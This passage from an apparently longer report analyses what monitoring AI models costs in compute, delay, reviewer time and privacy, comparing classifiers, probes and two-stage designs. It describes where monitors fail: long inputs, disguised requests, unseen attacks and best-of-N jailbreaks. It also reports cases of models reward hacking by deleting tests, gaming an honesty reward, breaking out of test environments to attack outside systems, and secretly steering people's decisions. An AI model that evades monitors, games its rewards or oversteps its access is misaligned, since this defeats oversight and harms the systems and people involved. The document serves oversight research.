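In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on the time people spend on production and on the organization's capability, meaning the condition of its equipment, processes and skills. Capability decays unless people spend time maintaining and improving it. When output falls short, managers can ask for more effort or invest in improvement. More effort helps immediately, whereas improvement takes time away from production and helps only later. People under pressure therefore cut back on improvement. Output rises, which seems to prove the managers right,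 but capability decays. When output falls again, managers tend to blame the workers and demand still more effort. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

Suppose a team spends 10% of its time on improvement, just enough to keep its capability steady. If it stops, its output immediately rises by 11%. If capability then decays by 2% a month, output stays above its old level for about five months, but is 13% below it after a year. A manager who looks only at the first quarter's results will conclude that the cut was a success.

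The federal agencies fit this model fairly well. Officials at two of the three that met the 2023 deadline, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work begun before the mandate. Many of the others lacked the staff and storage to catch up within two years. The State Department's alert rule also came from capability built up over time. The Commerce Department could get the fuller logs in June 2023, but it would still have lacked three years of experience using them.

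The model fits other parts of the evidence less well. In the model, a loss of capability eventually reduces output, so managers see that something is wrong even if they misunderstand the cause. A company that stops logging may never see a problem, because it no longer keeps the records that would reveal one. The neglect can therefore last longer than the model suggests. The model also doesn't explain why Microsoft charged for MailItemsAccessed. That was a decision about what to sell, and there is no sign that an overworked team was taking shortcuts.

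Organizations don't always neglect monitoring. About 200 Google engineers used Dapper, the company's tracing system, on a typical weekday, and the team that reviewed advertisements estimated that Dapper's data had helped it cut delays about a hundredfold. The team could get credit for this work because the problems it fixed had already happened. A log that is useful only after a break-in has no daily users to object when someone proposes to cut it.

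## What AI monitoring costs in computing power and delay

An AI monitor usually has to process the same text as the system it monitors, so computing can make up much of its overhead. Designs range from monitors that double the cost of running a model to ones that need less than a millionth of the computing of an ordinary text classifier.

### Counting the operations

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state that carries information about the text so far. The model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a text monitor with P parameters needs about 2PL operations to read L tokens.

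A probe reuses hidden states that the guarded model has already computed, so it doesn't process the text again. The simplest kind averages the states from one layer, then multiplies the average by a list of learned weights to get a score. Averaging L states of H numbers each takes about LH operations, and the rest of the computation is negligible.

For an exchange of 2,000 tokens, a monitor with 4 billion parameters needs 2 × 4 billion × 2,000 = 16 trillion operations. An averaging probe on states of 4,096 numbers needs about 8 million, or one two-millionth as many. A probe that reads every layer and scores every token needs more, about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The 4-billion-parameter monitor needs 8 billion per token, still about 21,000 times as many.

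If the monitor and the guarded model each process the same text once, the text's length cancels out, and the overhead is roughly the monitor's size divided by the guarded model's. A 4-billion-parameter monitor therefore adds about 10% to the computation of a 40-billion-parameter model. These formulas leave out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, so they underestimate the computation needed for very long texts.

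### A large model that reads the transcript

The design that uses the most computing gives the whole transcript to a large reasoning model, with instructions on what to look for. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it writes R tokens, monitoring takes about 2P(L + R) operations. With 500 tokens of reasoning about a 2,000-token exchange, a monitor as large as the guarded model adds 125% to the computing.

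Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, similarly warn that a monitor about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of a service. The Google DeepMind team tested several monitors on requests for help with cyberattacks, using a weighted error rate that penalizes false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 2.04% and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%, so paying for a stronger monitor didn't reduce errors. The comparison also understated Pro's relative cost, because it treated reasoning tokens as free.

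If a reasoning model must approve an answer before the user sees it, the user waits for the whole answer and then for the monitor's reasoning. A company can avoid this delay by running the monitor offline, and can save computing power by having it read only a sample of transcripts. In the example above, reading a random quarter of the transcripts would still add about 31% to the computing power used.

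### A separate classifier

A smaller model trained for a single task needs less computing power. Anthropic took this approach in 2025 to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the response as the main model writes it, and after each token estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the response. A language model generated the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

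The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders competing for cash rewards spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for a commercial product.

Anthropic then switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added many more examples of harmless content and reset the thresholds. The new version, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons, blocked 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal increase is fairly imprecise because it represents only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

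Later tests showed that judging prompts and responses separately left gaps. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but it used 50% more computing power than the pair, a drawback for a company already worried about a 24% overhead.

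### A retrained layer or a probe

The guarded model has already done most of the computation needed to interpret the text, so a monitor can reuse its results. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this at Anthropic, using prompts about biological weapons.

In the first, they retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier. After the model processes the prompt and a short question about whether it is harmful, the classifier uses the hidden states from the layers below. The researchers put its overhead at about 4%, and it detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier with an overhead of 25%. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

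The second method was a probe, with an assumed overhead of 0.1%. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which had an overhead of 0.6%. Averaging works badly on long inputs because 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 100,000 make up only 0.05% of the average. A better version scored each token, kept a running average in which the newest token counted for half, and used the highest value that average reached. Its performance fell between that of separate classifiers with overheads of 2% and 9%.

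Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret, so the 4% and 0.1% figures are illustrations rather than measurements. The attacks in the test set also came from people trying to break other classifiers, so someone trying to evade a probe might succeed more often.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* improved the probe by having it read every layer and by averaging its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. The paper also changed the training so that the probe could treat the harmless beginning of a harmful response as harmless. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to obtain weapons information, the probe missed only slightly more harmful responses than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than that classifier did.

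### Checking in two stages

A company can use a cheap monitor on all traffic and pass only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂

The first stage can afford many false alarms, since an alarm only leads to a second check and not to a refusal.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two such systems. In one, the first stage was a small classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so reducing the second stage's compute would save little. Anthropic therefore replaced the first stage with a probe, which used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The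 average fell to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the saving Anthropic reports.

The table compares the systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
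| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system therefore uses 3.5% as much computing as the older pair, not 3.5% of the guarded model's computing. If the older pair added 23.7% to the guarded model's computing, the new system adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing, because the second-stage classifier would still use the same amount.

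The safety evidence is encouraging but limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. A rate based on a single case could easily be several times too low, so the system may not be safer than the two in the middle of the table.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of this drop probably didn't come from the two-stage design. When the researchers rebuilt the older pair for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate by running the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it refuse anything.

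In Google DeepMind's two-stage system, the probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and passes only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the two could achieve a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error rate was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of requests, and rose when it passed on more. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the safest conclusion is that the combination was about as accurate as Flash and far cheaper. Google has since added probes to public versions of Gemini.

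A probe can also work in stages by itself, without a second language model. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) describe a probe that starts with a simple weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers and adds terms for how those numbers interact only while the verdict remains uncertain. This performed about as well as computing every term each time and took little more computation than a simple probe.

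The saving from two-stage monitoring depends on keeping f, the share of traffic the probe passes to the classifier, small. If the probe adds 0.1% overhead to all traffic and the classifier adds 25% to the traffic it checks, the total overhead is about 1.5% when f is 5.5%, but 5.1% when f is 20%. Weapons questions are rare and fairly distinctive, but requests for help with a cyberattack look much more like ordinary security work, so a company that screens for many kinds of misuse should expect a higher f.

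### Where cheap monitors fail

The second stage can't catch harmful requests that the first stage doesn't pass on. If the first stage passes on 90% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 86%. Spending more on the second stage could raise that to at most 90%.

Using a simple classifier to reduce monitoring costs can let through attacks unlike those in its training data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies fixed text rules, then a simple classifier based on word and character frequencies, and uses a neural network only if the classifier is unsure. The simple classifier can run on an ordinary processor, and one version cost 45 times less per request than the cheapest of the larger language-model classifiers tested. On familiar kinds of prompts, it decided 80% of cases without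 the neural network, with almost no loss of accuracy. On attacks from five collections it hadn't seen in training, it classified 72% as harmless with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the neural network.

Long inputs caused a similar failure at Google DeepMind. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. A plain averaging probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in long inputs, and a more elaborate design missed 88%. The probe the team chose, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3%, compared with 6% for Flash.

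| Google DeepMind's monitors | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed in long inputs | Missed when disguised by another AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 99% | 48% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6% | 21% |

The chosen probe solved the problem with long inputs but still missed twice as many disguised requests as Flash did. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. A probe that costs little to run can therefore still require considerable engineering work, especially if the company has to retrain it for each new model.

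A probe may also raise more false alarms in deployment than in testing. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors to flag 5% of harmless responses in one set of data, then tested them on new data. An averaging probe flagged 19% of the harmless responses, while Qwen3Guard, a separate text classifier, flagged 5.6%. A company that chose the probe to save computing power could block almost four times as many harmless responses as it had planned.

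### When the user waits

Offline monitoring adds no delay, and a blocking check adds delay only when the model or user has to wait for it. Suppose a model takes 300 milliseconds to process a prompt, and a small classifier reads the same prompt in 70 milliseconds on another machine. If both start together, the classifier finishes first and adds no delay. If the classifier starts only after the model has finished its answer, the user waits an extra 70 milliseconds.

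Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reach similar conclusions about Anthropic's designs. Small classifiers that read prompts needn't delay the first word of the answer. The retrained layer may delay it, because the guarded model first has to process the added question. A two-stage system delays only the exchanges that the first stage passes to the second. When the monitor checks responses, a probe can produce its score while the model is writing, but a separate classifier is always at least one step behind.

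Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured these delays on consumer graphics processors. The table also shows the share of harmful prompts each monitor caught when it flagged 1% of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Time per prompt | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a model that is already running | 4 ms | 80% |
| Same probe, running the model just for the check | 26 ms | 80% |
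| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 50 ms | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 74 ms | 93% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 90 ms | 30% |

The slowest classifier was also the least accurate, so a longer wait doesn't guarantee better detection. The probe ran on a slower laptop chip than the classifiers did, so the hardware difference can't explain its low delay. However, its detection figure comes from tests on small models with short, undisguised English prompts.

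Most chatbots display text as the model writes it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late to keep harmful text from the user. The company can hold back a short stretch of text for checking, but at 50 tokens a second, holding back 50 tokens delays the text by a second. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every token before releasing it, using a small add-on that reads selected layers of the model.

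Checking every token doesn't ensure an early alarm. The best streaming probe that Guan and colleagues tested typically raised its first alarm 14% of the way through a harmful response, compared with 3% for Qwen3Guard. In a 500-token response, that is after about 72 tokens for the probe and 17 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard added about 760,000 times as much computation as the probe. It caught 95% of harmful responses and the probe caught 91%, but it also raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe responses, compared with 1.7% for the probe.

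The software around the monitor also has to stop a flagged response in time. During tests of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of a response after the classifier had flagged it.

### Long agent transcripts

A coding agent may take 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in all, while a short chat has about 1,000. A monitor that reads each transcript once needs at least 200 times as much computation for the agent. The agent also takes far more computing power to run than the chat, so the percentage overhead need not rise much.

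Monitoring takes far more computation if the monitor rereads the transcript from the beginning at every step. For a transcript of 200 steps with 1,000 tokens each, it reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 20.1 million, about 100 times as many as reading the transcript once. Storing the intermediate results for earlier tokens avoids most of this repetition, and Anthropic's classifiers rely on such storage. A monitor that writes new reasoning at each step must still generate that reasoning every time.

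Monitoring also slows the task if each action must wait to be checked. A classifier that takes 74 milliseconds per action adds 15 seconds over the 200 actions. A reasoning model that takes 10 seconds per action (an invented figure) adds 33 minutes. Sending only the riskiest 5% of actions to the reasoning model would cut its delay to 100 seconds, but the rules that select those actions could miss a dangerous one.

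Checking the transcript offline avoids the delay but still takes computing power, although the company can run the check when its machines would otherwise be idle. A probe loses much of its advantage offline because the hidden states it reads normally disappear once the model has finished, so the company has to store them or run the model again. At two bytes per number, the states from one layer of width 4,096 would take up about 1.6 gigabytes for a 200,000-token transcript, compared with roughly a megabyte for the text. It is more sensible to run the probe while the agent works and store only its scores.

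### Which designs are cheap enough

Software vendors mostly avoided memory protections that added more than 5% to 10% overhead, and Google's bounds checks added 0.3%. The table compares the overhead of AI monitors with those figures.

| Design | What it reads | Added computing | Under 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model as large as the guarded model | Whole transcript | 100% or more | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Prompt and response separately | 23.7% | No |
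| Retrained final layer | Hidden states, plus a short question | About 4% (illustrative) | Yes |
| Probe, then classifier | Hidden states for all traffic, text for 5.5% | About 1% | Yes |
| Probe alone | Hidden states | About 0.1% (illustrative) | Yes |

For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models (an invented figure), the 2025 classifiers would cost $237 million and the two-stage system about $10 million. Even $10 million is more than most software companies would pay for one protection. Because AI models are so expensive to run, an AI developer might balk at a percentage increase in running costs that an ordinary software vendor would accept.

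Since January 2026, computing costs have been a weak excuse for a large developer to leave most of its traffic unscreened for requests about weapons or cyberattacks. A company that rents a model from someone else has a better excuse, because it usually can't read the model's hidden states and would have to pay for a separate text monitor.

Computing power and delay remain a plausible reason for not having a strong model read everything agents do. The designs that need little computing power learned to recognize harmful requests and answers from thousands of labeled examples. But an agent may use the same command to delete the wrong files as the right ones, so a monitor can tell the difference only by working out what the user wanted. That may take a model nearly as capable as the agent.

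## What AI monitoring costs in false alarms, staff time and privacy

A monitor that uses little computing power can still be expensive if people have to read what it flags. Suppose an AI service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 840 hours, a full day's work for 105 people.

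### Why most alarms are false

If a share p of sessions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share h of the harmful sessions and a share a of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are true is

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·a)

In the example, this is 0.9%. A monitor that caught every harmful session would raise only ten more alarms a day, so the workload depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The table shows some ways to reduce it, with invented error rates.

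| Arrangement | Harmful sessions found per day | False alarms per day | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 841 |
| Stricter threshold | 70 | 1,000 | 89 |
| Second monitor rereads the flags | 86 | 500 | 49 |
| People review a random tenth of the flags | 9 | 1,000 | 84 |

In the second row, a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.01%, but the monitor catches only 70% of harmful sessions. Each day, the company saves 752 hours of review but misses 20 more harmful sessions, which would have taken about 38 hours each to find. That is probably too much time to spend on catching a spam campaign, but well worth it to catch an attempt to build a biological weapon.

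In the third row, a stronger model rereads the flagged sessions and clears 95% of the false alarms, but also 5% of the true ones. This second check helps much less if both monitors wrongly flag the same innocent sessions.

Reviewing a random tenth of the flags takes about as long as reviewing everything above the stricter threshold, but finds far fewer harmful sessions. Sampling works better against people who keep trying, because someone with 20 harmful sessions has an 85% chance of having at least one reviewed (1 − 0.91²⁰).

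Information about who sent the text can also remove false alarms. After Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for outside contractors, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Excluding all the test traffic left 62. At five minutes per transcript, that cut the reading time from 100 hours to about five.

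After the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and found them in 9.2 million. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken people about 380 working years, so Claude read them instead. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of only about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out the relevant records, so a better threshold would not have helped.

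### How much people actually read

People review only a small fraction of the AI activity that developers monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collects figures from the companies' own documents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would take more than 200 full-time staff. OpenAI sends between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' records to human review.

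These shares alone aren't evidence that the companies are neglecting review. Anthropic's 50 transcripts may be enough if the automated filters that select them work well. But if the filters discard an important transcript, reviewers won't find it by reading a few hundred of the others.

OpenAI aims to send the more serious cases from its internal coding agents to human review within 30 minutes. Meeting this target requires more staff than the average workload alone would require. Suppose four serious alerts arrive per hour, at random times, and each takes ten minutes on average to review. One reviewer would be idle a third of the time, but under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, about a quarter of the alerts would still wait more than half an hour. With two reviewers, only 0.3% would. Keeping two people on duty day and night takes eight or nine employees, who would spend two-thirds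 of their time waiting for alerts, which a manager looking for savings could easily mistake for waste.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and measuring how long approvals wait. When alerts exceed the limit, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. A company can do this with its own agents, though their work then takes longer. Slowing a public chatbot to match the number of reviewers would be much harder, because customers might leave for a competitor.

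Reviewers can also make mistakes. In the opening example, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Ordinary accuracy figures are therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers are paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known failures among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

AI-written summaries may also make reviewers less independent. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. The trial concerned research decisions, so it didn't measure how often a misleading summary would lead a reviewer to dismiss an alarm, but the result is a good reason for a company to test this.

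Developers test their monitors with synthetic attacks, invented transcripts of a model doing something harmful. GovAI found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring, and that outsiders could not judge either system from the published information. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack reaches a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had reported independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

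GovAI wants companies to publish a figure for each stage because the losses compound. Suppose a monitor reads half of all activity and flags 90% of the attacks it reads. Filters then keep 80% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 90% of those that reach them. The company would catch about 32% of attacks (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), even though it could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate.

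Each confirmed problem then needs an investigation. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios report from September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something evaluators would consider problematic. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, some were failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces many cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its review had been slower than the company wanted. Investigating 30,000 cases at an hour each would take a team of 15 a year.

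### Anthropic's backlog of faulty training environments

The clearest account of an AI developer failing to keep up with its alarms comes from training, not from monitoring customers' conversations. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained in thousands of environments, each with a task and an automatic way to score the result. If a programming environment checks only whether the tests pass, the model may learn to delete the tests, an example of reward hacking. Anthropic believes that environments that permit or require cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behavior in its models.

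Anthropic has built tools to detect such problems since Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into automated reviews of every environment before and during training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty.

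By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each flag, and faults began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In some runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which it avoids because doing so may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company traced this to several wrong settings and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

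In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and let them back into training only after they were fixed. Every repaired environment needed a new certification.

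Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. The rarity of faults does little to excuse these dismissals. If 10% of environments are faulty and a monitor catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of the sound ones, two-thirds of its flags are correct. Reviewers should therefore expect a flagged environment to be faulty, even though a flag on a public chat is more likely to be a false alarm. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss and expects to work with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise.

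#### Comparison with a feature freeze

Software teams sometimes declare a feature freeze, which works because they stop adding features and only repair what they have. Anthropic's freeze worked for the same reason. Suppose a company builds 1,000 environments a week, 100 of them are faulty, and its staff can fix 60. After 13 weeks, it has a backlog of 520. If it stops building, the same staff need almost nine weeks to clear the backlog. If the builders help and the company fixes 130 a week, it needs only four, so having the builders do repairs matters as much as stopping new work.

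Finding faults became easy, but people still had to judge and repair them, as with the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. But Anthropic owned the faulty environments and could stop its own engineers from adding more. It also bore much of the loss, since bad environments make its models worse. Limited staff and the pace of new work therefore explain the backlog better than indifference to harm.

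A faulty training environment can be harder to undo than an ordinary bug. Repairing the code stops further damage, but a model that has already trained in the environment may keep the bad behavior. The company then has to return to an earlier copy of the model, as Anthropic did in February, or train the behavior out. Delaying the repair while training is still running therefore does much more harm than a similar delay in fixing a badly drawn menu.

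Anthropic tested the danger by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a high score. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that training on many exploitable environments can make a model behave dangerously. It doesn't show how much harm the smaller proportion of such environments in the production models' training did, and Anthropic says only that faulty environments may have contributed to that summer's incidents.

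Also in spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, not to the environment backlog. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

This second effort was closer to a usual feature freeze, because it delayed things that customers might have paid for. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year (an invented figure), 150 of them cost $15 million over three months, not counting the delayed products. Anthropic was willing to spend this before the public heard about the July incidents, because it had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. Its monitoring still had gaps afterwards, particularly in tests run by outside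 companies.

### Zero-retention contracts

Monitoring also requires text that customers may not want anyone else to keep. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. When businesses connect their software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for zero retention. Even with approval, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

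Under zero retention, a developer can still use blocking monitoring, because a classifier can check each request as it arrives and then discard it. But the developer can't compare requests over time. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. The attack would be obvious from all 300 requests together, even though each may look only mildly suspicious on its own.

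Stolen credentials pose a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look ordinary until someone compares them with the customer's usual activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests.

For these reasons, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Many businesses objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that some must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They also have to notify their own customers and change contracts when another company starts storing their data.

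On August 19, 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*). The text stays in storage that the customer controls, where automated programs examine related requests. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

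About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated programs look for signs of misuse over time and send flags to the customer's staff for review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

Both systems move much of the human review to the customer. This works well when a password is stolen, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It works less well when the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI would still get a warning, but most alarms about rare events are false, and its staff would struggle to identify the real ones without the text. The customer also needs enough staff to review all the false alarms.

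Neither developer promises zero retention in every case. OpenAI may withdraw it for particular customers and models after written notice. It may keep requests that its classifiers flag, and have people read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the rules for its most capable models as of November 2026, still sets a default retention period of 30 days. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready for them.

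### Logs as evidence in court

A log that a developer keeps for safety can also become evidence in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, arguing in part that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. They wanted OpenAI to save conversations that it would normally delete.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang first refused the plaintiffs' request that OpenAI preserve all its output logs, but asked in January 2025 whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say it would do so without an order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users had requested their deletion or privacy laws required it.

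OpenAI (2025) objected that the order forced it to break its promise to remove deleted conversations within 30 days, and that complying would take months of engineering time. It argued that the news organizations could study a sample of the tens of billions of conversations it kept anyway, and that they had no evidence that people who copied articles were more likely to delete their chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had infringed copyright.

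OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

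Logging therefore also creates legal risk. A developer that keeps more records has more to search, protect and possibly surrender, and some of those records may help its opponents in court. Customers also have reason to worry, because a court hearing a dispute that doesn't involve them can override a promise to delete their data. A short retention period gives only limited protection, since the 2025 order applied to records that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

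### When privacy is a real constraint

Privacy is a real constraint when a law, a contract or a user's deletion request limits what the developer may keep. A hospital that sends patient records to a model can't waive its patients' rights just to help the developer detect abuse. OpenAI's objection to the preservation order had some force because it concerned conversations that users had chosen to delete. But the objection is no reason for OpenAI not to monitor the tens of billions of conversations it keeps.

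Commercial pressure can look like a privacy concern. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic as backing away from its rule after businesses complained, and notes that OpenAI had moved first. Anthropic had argued that effective detection required storing data, yet it offered eligible customers zero retention before the replacement was ready. For those customers, it deferred a safety feature it considered important. The customers had real privacy obligations, but they could have kept using older models with zero retention. Anthropic would then have risked losing their business on its newest models to OpenAI.

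The decision may still have been reasonable. Anthropic limited the exception to eligible customers' internal applications, kept its blocking classifiers running and can withdraw the exception if someone misuses it. An approved bank is probably less likely to attempt a cyberattack than an anonymous account, though someone who stole the bank's credentials might attempt one.

The new systems also make part of the privacy problem an engineering problem. If they work as described, a developer can compare requests over time without its employees reading them. A developer that refuses any such monitoring for privacy reasons should have to explain why these systems don't suit its customers. A small company may reasonably say it can't afford to build one, but that explanation would be less convincing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

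Customer privacy explains even less about the gaps in how developers monitor the agents they use internally. A developer sets the terms under which its employees use these agents and owns most of the systems the agents work on, so a customer's zero-retention contract is rarely the reason it doesn't log them. The developer may still need to restrict who reads the logs, because the agents may handle employees' messages or confidential customer files.

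## Monitoring gaps inside OpenAI and Anthropic

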